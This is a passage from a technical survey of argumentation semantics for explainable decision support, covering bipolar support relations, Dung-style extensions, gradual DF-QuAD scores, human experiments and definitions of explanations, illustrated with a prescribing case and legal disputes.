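People in a discussion often support each other's arguments, but Čyras and colleagues note that ASPIC+, ABA and DeLP consider only attacks between arguments. A bipolar argumentation framework is a graph with two kinds of arrow, one for attack and one for support. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) makes an empirical case for including support.

The difficulty is what the support arrow means. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, compare three proposals:

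- **Deductive support:** if X supports Y, then anyone who accepts X must accept Y.
- **Necessary support:** if X supports Y, then anyone who accepts Y must accept X.
- **Evidential support:** some arguments, called prima facie arguments, stand without help. Any other argument needs a chain of support that leads back to one of them.

The choice matters because a support arrow can create new attacks. Suppose that X deductively supports Y and that Z attacks Y. Anyone who accepts Z must reject Y, and must then reject X too, so Z in effect attacks X. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) gives two such rules for each of the first two readings:

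| If X supports Y and... | Deductive reading | Necessary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Z attacks X | Nothing follows | Z also attacks Y |
| Z attacks Y | Z also attacks X | Nothing follows |
| X attacks Z | Nothing follows | Y also attacks Z |
| Y attacks Z | X also attacks Z | Nothing follows |

The columns mirror each other because reversing a deductive support arrow gives a necessary one. *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics* (2025) describes how a program can add the extra attacks, drop the support arrows and then treat the graph as an ordinary one. The new attacks can lead to further ones, so *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) applies the deductive rules repeatedly.

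The evidential reading instead restricts which attacks count. An argument can't attack anything unless a chain of support connects it back to a prima facie argument.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex use the example of a scholarship to show that the right reading of support depends on context. An honors degree supports getting the scholarship, and a bad mark rules out honors. If honors is the only route to the scholarship, the support is necessary and the bad mark also counts against the scholarship. If a low family income is another route, a deductive reading fits better, and a student with a bad mark could still get the scholarship.

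These two readings fit the prescribing case less well. Let R be the argument that the patient has emphysema because a lung specialist reported it, and let R support A3. A pharmacist then attacks A3 by arguing that emphysema is no reason to avoid a betablocker that acts mainly on the heart. Under the deductive reading, the pharmacist's argument also attacks R, although it has nothing to do with whether the patient has emphysema.

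The necessary reading avoids this mistake but can go wrong when an argument has more than one supporter. Suppose a breathing test also indicates emphysema and so supports A3. An objection to the specialist's report still counts against A3, even though the test would be enough on its own.

Prakken describes the general form of this problem in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*. Two arguments may support different premises of a third, which then needs both, or they may support the same premise, in which case either is enough. The graph of arrows is the same in both cases. Prakken's solution is to put the support inside the argument, as ASPIC+ does with sub-arguments. A3 would then have two versions, one resting on the report and one on the breathing test, and an objection to the report would defeat only the first.

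Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex had argued earlier that combining a supporting argument with the one it supports is unnatural in a debate, because someone who backs up another person's argument is not rewriting it. Prakken responds by keeping the original argument alongside the combined one and letting the judge of the debate decide which is relevant. If John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, Mary may add that Nixon attended Quaker services, and Bob may reply that he went only to please his wife. A judge who already accepts that Nixon was a Quaker can ignore both Mary and Bob, but a judge who accepts it only because of Mary's evidence must consider both.

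The evidential reading handles the specialist and the breathing test better. The pharmacist's objection applies only to A3, and A3 needs only one surviving line of evidence. To represent premises that must be taken together, evidential systems let a set of arguments act as a single supporter, as *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) explains. Prakken's later paper *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* examines the standard theory of bipolar frameworks as a whole and concludes that it has still largely not been validated as a theory of rational argument.

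### A support arrow in a contract dispute

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, apply a bipolar framework to an imaginary dispute under Italian law. A company called Cube hired a freelancer, Francis, to develop software, and now refuses to pay the full price. Four of their nine arguments are, in slightly shortened form:

- **C1:** Francis did not fully deliver, so Cube should pay less.
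- **C2:** The software does not meet all the agreed criteria.
- **F1:** Francis fulfilled the contract within reasonable expectations and deserves full payment.
- **F4:** The contract specified no penalties for non-conformities.

C1 and F1 attack each other, C2 supports C1, and F4 attacks C1. Surprisingly, F4 also supports C2, so one of Francis's defenses backs up Cube's complaint. Prajescu and Confalonieri explain that by mentioning the lack of penalties, Francis "implicitly confirms" that non-conformities might exist.

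On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts that the contract had no penalty clause must accept that the software is defective. This is wrong, since people often fulfill contracts without penalty clauses. The extra attacks are just as odd. F4 supports C2, which supports C1, and C1 attacks F1, so F4 attacks Francis's own main claim. F4 also attacks C1, which it indirectly supports, so F4 attacks itself.

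Reading the support as necessary is no better, since it would mean that software can fail to meet the agreed criteria only if the contract has no penalty clause. Here C1 attacks itself, because it depends on F4, which attacks it.

The evidential reading produces no self-attack, but F4 is C2's only supporter. If C2 needs support, Cube's complaint rests entirely on a missing clause and would fail if Francis stopped mentioning it. The natural evidence for C2 would be a test of the software against the criteria. If C2 needs no support, the arrow from F4 to C2 is unnecessary.

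So none of the three readings fits the arrow. The earliest bipolar frameworks would allow it because they left support undefined, but then a reader could conclude very little from it.

The structure of C1 suggests that F4 was mistaken for an admission that delivery was incomplete. In C1, the step is from incomplete delivery to a lower payment, and F4 is best read as an undercut of that step, meaning that a lower payment does not follow even if something was missing. An undercut does not dispute the premise, which in conversation can easily sound like admitting it. Lawyers often argue both that their client did nothing wrong and that no penalty would be due even if the client had. If Francis's tone did suggest a guilty conscience, the evidence would be that Francis raised the point, which is a different premise from F4.

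Another arrow in the same graph represents a real admission. Cube argues that Francis exploited the contract's loose terms to deliver bad software (C3), which supports Francis's argument that the terms were ambiguous (F3). The deductive reading fits well, because Francis could exploit loose terms only if the terms were loose. F3 attacks C2, so C3 attacks C2 as well. This attack is fair, because Cube complains both that the software misses the agreed criteria and that the agreement was vague about them.

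The arrow from F4 to C2 does not affect the verdict. Nothing attacks F4, and Prajescu and Confalonieri state that a justified supporter can be enough to justify an argument, yet they count C2 as defeated by F3. Cube wins because the software had serious bugs and the company paid extra to have them fixed. But an explanation that included the whole graph would show Francis that one of his defenses supported the other side.

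### Conflicts among three or more statements

Arrows between pairs of arguments can also misstate a conflict. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* gives the example of a university whose recorded facts include that KD is an undergraduate course, that Victor assists on KD, and that Victor teaches another course, KR. Under the university's rules, anyone who assists on an undergraduate course is a teaching assistant, anyone who teaches a course is a lecturer, and no lecturer is a teaching assistant. Any two of the three facts can therefore be true together, but not all three.

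Suppose each fact is an argument. If there are attacks between every pair, at most one fact can survive, and the graph wrongly suggests that Victor can't teach KR if KD is an undergraduate course. If there are no attacks, all three survive. The same problem arises for a patient who can safely take any two of three drugs but not all three. The patient gets one drug if there are attacks between every pair and all three if there are none.

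The remedy is a collective attack, in which a set of arguments together attacks another argument. The arguments for the first two drugs together attack the argument for the third, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Neither argument in a pair attacks anything alone.

*Dialogue-based Explanations* criticizes ASPIC+ and ABA because their notion of a contrary relates only two sentences at a time. This is true, but ASPIC+ can work around it with a strict rule such as "drug 1 and drug 2 → not drug 3", which combines two arguments into one that can rebut the argument for the third drug. However, someone has to write such a rule for each combination, and the language must have negation, which the database language Datalog lacks. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) instead generalizes the target of an attack, so that one argument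 can deny that several of another's conclusions are true together without identifying which is false.

Sometimes two arguments have to combine because each is too weak alone. In another of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples, a driver has hit a pedestrian, who argues that the driver had enough time to stop. The driver replies that he reacted as well as he could, but this may not defeat the pedestrian's argument unless visibility was also poor. Drawing the driver's reaction and the poor visibility as separate attack arrows would mean that either was sufficient, so the driver would seem to need much less evidence than he does.

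### What the relations show a user

The simplest benefit is that the user sees which objections factored into the decision. Čyras and colleagues give an explanation of why a film recommender did not suggest *Hulk* to a user called Ana. It contains both the argument for recommending the film and the undefeated argument against it, so Ana can see what outweighed the reason to suggest it.

The part of an argument that an objection attacks also suggests how to answer the objection. A bare arrow from A3 to A2 omits this information. A doctor who wants to prescribe betablockers despite A3 can check A3's premise *e* against the patient's record, or ask whether the exception in r3 covers the particular drug. A better clinical trial for r2 would not help against A3, because A3 is an undercut, but it could help against A1, which rebuts A2 and may win only because r1 ranks higher.

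A ranking settles a conflict without giving a reason, so a doctor who is told only that r1 ranks above r2 still doesn't know why. Modgil and Prakken point out that a knowledge base can sometimes replace a ranking with an undercut, which makes the reason explicit. For example, instead of ranking the penguin rule above the bird rule, it can state that the bird rule does not apply to penguins. For A1 and A2, this would mean writing down when diuretics are the better choice, if this is known.

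Failed attacks are also worth displaying. E attacks A4 and loses, so a graph of defeats alone would omit this attack. A doctor who trusts the file needs to know that the program considered the emphysema entry and ranked the evidence of a mix-up above it. That ranking was stipulated, and the doctor may have good reason to reject it.

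## The assessment layer: which arguments are accepted

After a program determines which attacks succeed as defeats, it must work out which arguments to accept. It can't reject every argument that has a defeater, because the defeater may itself be defeated. For example, A3 defeats the argument for betablockers, but A4 defeats A3, so the argument for betablockers may still be acceptable.

Most work on this problem builds on a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung left out the content of the arguments and kept only the argumentation framework, a graph with a node for each argument and an arrow for each defeat. A semantics is a rule that picks out, for any such graph, the sets of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. These sets are its extensions. (Many authors draw arrows for attacks and never compare strengths. The definitions stay the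 same, with every attack counting as a defeat.)

### Defense and extensions

The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member defeats another member or itself.
- A set **defends** an argument if it contains a defeater for each of that argument's defeaters.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **complete extension** is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
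- The **grounded extension** is the smallest complete extension.
- A **preferred extension** is a complete extension that is not part of any larger one.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it.

Someone who holds an admissible set of arguments can answer every objection in the graph to those arguments. This requirement is weak, since even the empty set meets it. Completeness also requires that anyone who can answer all the objections to an argument accept it.

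*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) describes a simple way to find the grounded extension. The method accepts every argument that has no defeaters, discards every argument those defeat, and repeats both steps on the remaining arguments until there is nothing new to accept. The result is unique, and every other complete extension contains it.

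Every graph also has at least one preferred extension, but it may have several. Every stable extension is preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension. Suppose witness A testifies that B is a liar, B testifies that C is, and C testifies that A is. Any two of these arguments conflict, so a conflict-free set can contain only one of them, and that one does not defeat the argument that defeats it. The graph therefore has no stable extension. Cramer and van der Torre (2023) tabulate six small graphs in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, and three of them have no stable extension. This makes stable semantics awkward for a program that must always give an answer.

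### The prescribing case

Suppose first that nobody has noticed the mix-up in the files, so there are only A1, A2 and A3, and that nobody has ranked r1 and r2. A1 and A2 then defeat each other, and A3 defeats A2. (The bare premises H and E are also arguments, but leaving them out does not change the result for the two drugs.)

Nothing defeats A3, so the program accepts it and discards A2. Only A2 defeats A1, so the program accepts A1 as well. The only complete extension is {A1, A3}, so it is also the grounded extension and the only preferred one. It is also stable, because A3 defeats A2, the only argument outside it.

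The extension contains A3 although A3 does not mention diuretics. A doctor who asks why the program recommends diuretics and not betablockers needs both arguments, because A1 gives hypertension as the reason for diuretics and A3 uses emphysema to remove the competing recommendation. A1 could also have defended itself by defeating A2 in return, but that would only have produced a tie.

A4 produces that tie. Nothing defeats A4, so A3 is out, and A1 and A2 still defeat each other. There are now three complete extensions: {A4}, {A1, A4} and {A2, A4}. The grounded extension is {A4}, which contains no prescription. The other two are both preferred and stable.

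| Arguments | Ranking of r1 and r2 | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A3 | Any | {A1, A3} | {A1, A3} |
| A1 to A4 | None | {A4} | {A1, A4} and {A2, A4} |
| A1 to A4 | r1 above r2 | {A1, A4} | {A1, A4} |
| A1 to A4 | r2 above r1 | {A2, A4} | {A2, A4} |

As long as A3 stands, the ranking makes no difference, because A3 is an undercut. Once A4 has removed A3, the ranking decides everything.

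When there are several extensions, an argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics with A4 and no ranking, A4 is sceptically accepted, A1 and A2 are only credulously accepted, and A3 belongs to no extension.

Authors disagree about what to call the remaining arguments. Rahwan and colleagues count an argument as rejected if it belongs to no extension. In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) call an argument strongly rejected only if every extension contains an argument against it, and undecided if it is neither strongly rejected nor in every extension. Under grounded semantics, {A4} is the only extension, so A2 is rejected by Rahwan and colleagues' definition but undecided by Guillaume and colleagues'. A doctor should hear "undecided", because the only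 remaining argument against betablockers is the one for another drug, which is equally well supported.

When the arguments tie, a program that acts only on sceptical acceptance will prescribe nothing and leave the hypertension untreated. A program that stops at the first preferred extension it finds will name a drug and can print a justification for it, but the choice will depend on its search order. It would be better to show the doctor both extensions and ask for a reason to rank r1 and r2.

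### From arguments to statements

Doctors mostly want to know whether to believe a statement, such as "prescribe diuretics", and several arguments may support the same statement. A strict test requires a single argument for the statement to belong to every extension. A looser test requires only that every extension contain some argument for it, even if the argument differs between extensions.

The tests give different results when A1 and A2 are tied. Let *t* be "give this patient a drug for hypertension", and add the strict rules *d → t* and *b → t*. One preferred extension now contains an argument for *t* based on diuretics, and the other contains one based on betablockers. No argument for *t* is in both, so *t* fails the strict test but passes the looser one. Logicians call conclusions like *t* floating conclusions.

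Here the looser test gives the sensible answer, since the only open question is which drug to give. It does not always work. Suppose one witness saw the suspect reach the bank by car and another saw the suspect arrive on foot at the same moment. Both accounts put the suspect at the bank, but at least one witness is wrong, which is a reason to trust both less. Rahwan and colleagues report that the philosopher John Horty wrote a paper on such counterexamples in 2002 and found that most people who heard one of them were suspicious of the floating conclusion.

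### Two verdicts that do not follow from their graphs

Prajescu and Confalonieri, whose example of a contract dispute raised the problem of the support arrow, also work through two cases that contain only attacks. They list every attack, so readers can recompute the results.

The traffic case is the dispute between the driver and the pedestrian, who was crossing on red while the driver had a green light. P marks the pedestrian's arguments and D the driver's:

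| Argument | Attackers |
|---|---|
| P1: The driver is at fault. | D1, D2, D3 |
| D1: The accident is the pedestrian's fault. | P1, P5 |
| D2: The pedestrian crossed on red. | P2 |
| P2: The pedestrian is a child who does not understand traffic rules. | None |
| D3: The pedestrian ran into the street unpredictably. | P3 |
| P3: The driver had enough time to stop. | D4 |
| D4: The driver reacted as best he could. | P4 |
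| P4: The driver was distracted. | D4 |
| P5: The driver was speeding. | None |

(Prajescu and Confalonieri describe P1 and D1 as attacking each other but omit this pair from their formal list. The extensions are the same either way.)

P2 and P5 have no attackers, so they belong to every complete extension, and D2 and D1 belong to none. The grounded extension is {P2, P5}. The remaining arguments depend on D4 and P4, which attack each other. If the driver was distracted, P4 defeats D4, so P3 is accepted, D3 is rejected, and P1 has no attackers left. If the driver reacted as best he could, D4 defeats both P3 and P4, so D3 is accepted and defeats P1. The two preferred extensions are therefore {P1, P2, P3, P4, P5} and {P2, P5, D3, D4}. The claim that the pedestrian was at fault fails in both, and the claim that the driver was at fault succeeds in only one.

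Prajescu and Confalonieri nevertheless conclude that the pedestrian wins, because they take preferred semantics to select the "largest complete extension" and the pedestrian's set has five members. But a preferred extension is maximal by inclusion, meaning that no complete extension contains all its members and more. {P2, P5, D3, D4} meets this condition with only four members. The rival set they consider, {D1, D2, D3, D4}, is not complete, because no argument attacks P2 or P5.

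Counting members would be a bad rule anyway, because the driver could win by replacing D3 with three arguments: that the pedestrian ran, that the pedestrian appeared suddenly, and that the pedestrian gave no warning. If each had the same attacker and target as D3, the driver's set would have six members.

Prajescu and Confalonieri come close to a better way of reaching the same verdict. They remark that the driver has to prove that he did everything he could, and that D4 fails if he can't. Without D4, the only complete extension is {P1, P2, P3, P4, P5}, so the pedestrian wins because the driver hasn't met his burden of proof. The driver can try to meet that burden by producing evidence, but he can do nothing useful with the information that his set was smaller.

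The copyright case goes wrong more seriously. A blogger, Bob, posted extracts from a new book, and the publisher, Hero, sued:

| Argument | Attackers |
|---|---|
| H1: Bob used the extracts unlawfully. | B1, B2, B3 |
| B1: Bob's use was lawful. | H1, H3 |
| B2: Bob named the book and its author. | None |
| B3: Bob used brief extracts for criticism. | H2 |
| H2: The extracts gave away the main plot points. | None |
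| H3: The article discouraged purchases and so competed with the book. | B4 |
| B4: Bob had no commercial goals. | H4, H5 |
| H4: The article reduced sales and caused a loss. | None |
| H5: Bob's blog has advertisements, so he profited. | None |

B2, H2, H4 and H5 have no attackers. They remove H1, B3 and B4. With B4 removed, H3 is accepted and removes B1. The only complete extension is therefore {B2, H2, H3, H4, H5}, and every semantics defined above gives the same answer. It contains neither H1 nor B1, so on this graph no acceptable argument shows whether Bob broke the law.

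Prajescu and Confalonieri instead report {H1, H2, H3, H4, H5} as the preferred extension and conclude that the publisher wins. This set is not even admissible, because B2 attacks H1 and nothing attacks B2.

The mistake may be in the graph rather than the verdict. Prajescu and Confalonieri summarize Italian law as saying that quoting a work is fair if the writer names the author and title and uses the extract for discussion or criticism. Bob must meet both conditions, but the graph lets B2 alone defeat H1. If B2 and B3 attacked H1 collectively, H2 would block the attack by defeating B3. The only complete extension would then be {B2, H1, H2, H3, H4, H5}, so the publisher would win, though Bob's argument that he named the author would still be accepted.

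A fluent verdict can disagree with its own graph. Both of these verdicts are plausible accounts of the case and mostly use the semantics' terms correctly, so a reader who did not recompute them would have no reason to be suspicious. An easy remedy is to compute the extensions by program and check that any written explanation agrees with them. If the result looks legally wrong, as in Bob's case, someone can look for the faulty arrow.

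### Numerical strengths

A gradual semantics gives each argument a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1, whereas an extension only includes or excludes it. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts DF-QuAD among the most popular gradual semantics. Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced DF-QuAD in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*.

Each argument starts with a base score, v₀, which is its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. The attackers and supporters then adjust it in two steps, for which Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, give the formulas. The first step combines the strengths of all the attackers into one number, vₐ. Two attackers with strengths x and y combine to x + y − xy, and further attackers join in the same way. With no attackers, vₐ is 0. The supporters combine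 by the same rule into vₛ. The second step moves the base score down or up:

- If vₐ ≥ vₛ, the strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).
- If vₐ < vₛ, the strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).

To apply this to the prescribing case, leave out A1 for the moment, because the original method does not allow cycles and A1 and A2 attack each other. That leaves the chain in which A4 attacks A3 and A3 attacks A2. With a base score of 0.5 for each argument and no supporters, the strengths are:

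- **A4:** 0.5, since it has no attackers.
- **A3:** 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- **A2:** 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

If A3 had no attacker, it would keep its strength of 0.5 and reduce A2 to 0.25. A4 therefore restores half the strength that A2 would otherwise lose to A3.

By contrast, the only complete extension of the same chain is {A2, A4}. A4 removes A3 entirely, so A2 has the same status as if A3 had never existed, which is called full reinstatement. DF-QuAD reproduces this only if A4 has a strength of 1, in which case A3 falls to 0 and A2 returns to 0.5.

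Partial recovery is right if 0.5 means that the evidence of a mix-up is only moderately good, because there is then still some chance that the patient has emphysema, and A2 should be weaker. But the hospital's evidence was good enough to rank A4 above E, so A4's score should be close to 1 and A3's close to 0.

The difference can change the recommendation. Rago, Čyras and Toni adapt the method to graphs with cycles, giving every argument a base score of 0.5. When A1 is back in the graph, the strengths have to satisfy two equations at once:

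- A1 = 0.5 × (1 − A2)
- A2 = 0.5 × (1 − A1) × (1 − 0.25)

The solution is about 0.38 for A1 and 0.23 for A2. Preferred semantics left the two drugs tied, but DF-QuAD ranks diuretics higher, only because of an objection that probably belongs to another patient. The result also depends on the base scores, since raising A2's above two thirds with the others unchanged would put betablockers ahead.

So a program that reports strengths also has to explain the base scores. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) allows a base score to represent either an argument's importance or confidence in its validity. These could differ widely for A3, since emphysema is a serious reason to avoid betablockers even when the evidence for it is poor. The paper's medical example gives every argument a base score of 0.5 and, using a related method, ranks antiviral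 drugs and antibiotics equal at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31. The authors treat this as a ranking for a clinician to consider, not as a decision. They also note that it is unclear whether existing methods keep such rankings stable when the scores change slightly.

Researchers choose among gradual methods partly by their formal properties. *Argumentation for Common Ground* compares DF-QuAD with a method called QEM and notes that both satisfy monotonicity, but only QEM satisfies it strictly. Monotonicity means roughly that adding opposition never makes an argument stronger, and strict monotonicity means that it always makes the argument weaker. In DF-QuAD, a single attacker of strength 1 brings vₐ to 1, so further attackers change nothing. That seems reasonable when the first objection to a drug is that it would certainly kill the patient, because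 a second objection adds little.

A strength also belongs to a whole argument, so the doctor cannot tell from A3's score of 0.25 whether the doubt concerns the emphysema or the rule about betablockers. According to *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025), researchers have only recently started to study the use of gradual semantics with structured arguments.

### Do people judge arguments this way?

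If people assess arguments very differently from the program, they may find its verdict baffling even when they understand each argument. Rahwan and colleagues ran the first experiments to compare human judgments with Dung's semantics. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and showed them short arguments one at a time. One set began with the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The counterargument was that the battery is working because it was new that day, and the reply was that nobody had changed the battery because the garage was closed that day.

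After each step, the participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six such sets, the average rating was 5.9 for the original argument alone, 4.0 after the counterargument and 5.2 after the reply. The reply restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence. All the standard semantics predict the fall and the rise, but none predicts that the recovery will be incomplete.

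This looks like support for gradual semantics, and several researchers have cited it as such. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested the idea on 390 volunteers, 130 in each of three experiments. When they repeated the original procedure, they found the same effect, with an average of 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the reply.

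In their other two experiments, they looked for a different cause. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection makes people think of others. If so, showing all three arguments at once might avoid the effect, but the average rating was still only 5.12. Showing people the relevant general rules beforehand (for example, that a car halts if its battery fails) raised all the ratings, but the drop remained.

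Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues still doubt that the participants were penalizing an argument for having had an attacker. The participants may have inferred a different graph from the one the experimenters intended. "The battery is not working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so a participant could reasonably read the attack as mutual, like the one between E and A4 in the prescribing case. Even preferred semantics would then accept the original argument only credulously, so we would expect a lower rating.

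Guillaume and colleagues dealt with this by having 130 students at the University of Luxembourg draw the attacks themselves. The students answered alone, discussed the arguments in groups of three to five, and answered alone again. Before the discussion, they drew about 64% of the attacks the theory predicted, and afterwards about 80%. They also marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided.

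The study used three graphs. The simplest was the chain of three arguments, on which all the semantics agree, and most students gave the predicted answers after discussion. In the other two graphs, an argument A has one attacker, B, and the arguments against B also conflict with one another:

| Arguments against B | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 | Most students, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
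| Two, attacking each other | A undecided | A accepted | A accepted | A accepted |
| Three, attacking one another in a ring | A undecided | A undecided | A accepted | A accepted |

CF2, a less well-known semantics, does not require an extension to defend its members. It works through the graph in the direction of the arrows. When it reaches a group of arguments that attack one another in a cycle, it picks as many as it can without conflict, then discards whatever those attack. In the ring, it can pick any one of the three arguments. Each choice removes B, so A is accepted every time.

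The students' final judgments matched CF2 in 72.4% of cases, preferred semantics in 68.0% and grounded semantics in 49.2%. Guessing would match about a third of the time. The poor result for grounded semantics is consistent with a second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, in which 47 people regained about as much confidence when the two replies contradicted each other as when there was only one. The advantage of CF2 over preferred semantics has weaker evidence behind it, from 25 students who all read the same set of arguments about the ring. Of their 50 final judgments on A and B, 28 agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither.

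A harder test gave a different result for grounded semantics. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to find buried treasure on an imaginary island where the inhabitants accuse one another of being untrustworthy. The students saw twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, each alongside the text. CF2 predicted 75.5% of the final answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%.

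The high score for grounded semantics is less impressive because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever there was any doubt would match it almost perfectly. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent. Of the other 49, 22 followed grounded semantics wherever their answers were coherent. Among the remaining 27, CF2 predicted about 80% of answers, and preferred and grounded semantics about 74% and 73%. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task pushed more people towards the simple strategy of ticking "undecided". If they are right, users may sometimes agree with a cautious program only because the graph is too complicated.

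Only 33% of the judgments by those 27 students fitted CF2 on one graph, which contained a ring of six arguments. CF2 allows someone to accept just two arguments on opposite sides of such a ring, while most other semantics require every second one. Cramer and van der Torre have since designed a semantics called SCF2 that handles the six-argument ring as most of the students did and otherwise stays close to CF2. SCF2 fits the treasure data slightly better than CF2 or grounded semantics, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the same data helped to motivate its design.

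The semantics that best predicts which arguments people accept is not necessarily the one programs should use. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probabilities, and nobody takes this as a refutation of probability theory. They still accept a weaker role for experiments, because a standard of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, so that people can follow it.

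CF2 also has a drawback for rule-based systems. Cramer and Guillaume note that it can break strict rules when combined with ASPIC+. For example, a program might accept that a patient takes drugs 1 and 2, and have a strict rule that anyone taking both must not take drug 3, but not accept that this patient must not take drug 3.

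## Which accepted arguments make up the explanation

A hospital's knowledge base could produce an extension with hundreds of arguments, most of them irrelevant to one patient's blood pressure. Listing them all would be a poor answer to "why diuretics?". The same problem arises with only four arguments. Once A4 has removed A3, one of the two preferred extensions is {A1, A4}, but A4 is not a reason for diuretics. It even helps the case for betablockers by removing an objection to them.

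### Arguments that take part in the defense

Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, select arguments by relevance. They define X as defending Y if X is Y itself, if X attacks an attacker of Y, or if a chain of such steps leads from X to Y. A set is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend one member, called the topic. An explanation of an argument is a related admissible set with that argument as its topic.

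One example is about choosing a place to stay in London. The argument for a college residence faces two objections: one could stay at the John Howard Hotel instead, or at the Ritz. There are three replies: neither hotel is cheap, the John Howard is not quiet, and the Ritz is fully booked. Another argument, that London has good public transport, is true but irrelevant to the choice, so no explanation includes it.

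The price reply answers both objections, so it gives the minimal explanation, the one with the fewest arguments. The noise and booking replies together give another explanation, which is compact (nothing can be dropped) but not minimal. The verbose explanation contains all three replies.

In the prescribing case, before A4 is added, A1 has two explanations, {A1} and {A1, A3}. {A1} is enough on its own because A1 defends itself by defeating A2 in return. After A4 is added, {A1} is the only explanation of A1, and A2 gains the explanation {A2, A4}. The minimal explanation of diuretics is therefore {A1} both times, although diuretics win before A4 is added and only tie afterwards.

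### Why rejection needs its own definition

Before A4 is added, A2 belongs to no admissible set. It therefore has no related admissible explanation, and this method cannot be used to answer "why not betablockers?". An argument is acceptable only if every attacker is answered, so one unanswered attacker is enough to exclude it. An argument's acceptance is therefore explained by its defenders and its rejection by its attackers.

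In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) define separate basic explanations for accepting and not accepting an argument. The explanation for accepting an argument contains the members of an extension that defend it, directly or indirectly. The explanation for not accepting it contains the argument's direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not attack.

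An explanation of credulous acceptance needs only one extension, while an explanation of sceptical acceptance needs all of them. For rejection, one extension without the argument is enough to explain why it is not sceptically accepted, but explaining why it is not credulously accepted requires all extensions. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020), an earlier version, merged the sets from different extensions into one, which could combine arguments that cannot be accepted together. The 2024 version keeps the sets separate.

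The basic answer to both "why diuretics?" and "why not betablockers?" is {A1, A3} before A4 is added and {A1} afterwards. This is informative for betablockers because it shows that the only remaining objection to them is the case for diuretics.

### Sufficient and necessary arguments

A basic explanation can still be long, so Borg and Bex also define which arguments are sufficient and which are necessary:

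- A set is **sufficient for accepting** an argument if it is conflict-free and defends both itself and that argument against every attacker.
- An argument is **necessary for accepting** another if every admissible set that contains the second also contains the first.
- A set is **sufficient for rejecting** an argument if it contains a direct attacker. Indirect attackers can also be sufficient, under further conditions.
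- An argument is **necessary for rejecting** another if deleting the first from the graph would make the second acceptable.

All the arguments in these sets must also be relevant, meaning that they directly or indirectly attack or defend the argument in question.

Before A4 is added, {A1} is sufficient for accepting diuretics, so A3 is not necessary. A1 and A3 are each sufficient for rejecting betablockers, but only A3 is necessary. A3 would still defeat A2 if A1 were removed, but removing A3 would leave the two drugs tied, and betablockers would appear in one preferred extension. Looking for the necessary argument therefore identifies the emphysema as the reason for rejecting betablockers, which is the answer a doctor would want.

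Sufficiency is less helpful here. It does not distinguish A1 from A3, although A1 alone could only produce a tie. Once A4 is added, A3 still counts as sufficient for rejecting betablockers, because the definition requires a direct attacker but not an acceptable one. A program that followed the definition literally could cite the emphysema entry even after accepting evidence that it belongs to another patient. Requiring the attacker to belong to some extension would prevent this.

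Borg and Bex point out that a sufficient set can be smaller than a minimal explanation. This happens because their minimal explanation is the smallest of the basic explanations, and each basic explanation includes every defender in its extension. Before A4 is added, there is only one preferred extension, so the minimal explanation is {A1, A3}, although {A1} is sufficient. In one of their own examples, the only preferred extension contains four defenders of an argument, so the minimal explanation lists all four, although either of two pairs would be sufficient. Fan and Toni's minimal explanations do not have this problem in either example, because they are the smallest of all the related admissible sets.

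The necessary arguments are those that belong to every sufficient set, so there may be very few, or none apart from the argument being explained. A premise can be necessary even when no argument is. When the two drugs tie, neither A1 nor A2 is necessary for the floating conclusion "give this patient a drug for hypertension", but both start from the premise *h*, that the patient has hypertension, so *h* is necessary.

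### Strong explanations

Ulbricht and Wallner use a different requirement in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2021). A set S is a strong explanation of an argument if the argument remains credulously accepted in every part of the graph that contains S. The argument must still belong to some extension whichever arguments outside S are deleted.

Their example is a debate in 2020 about holding a conference online:

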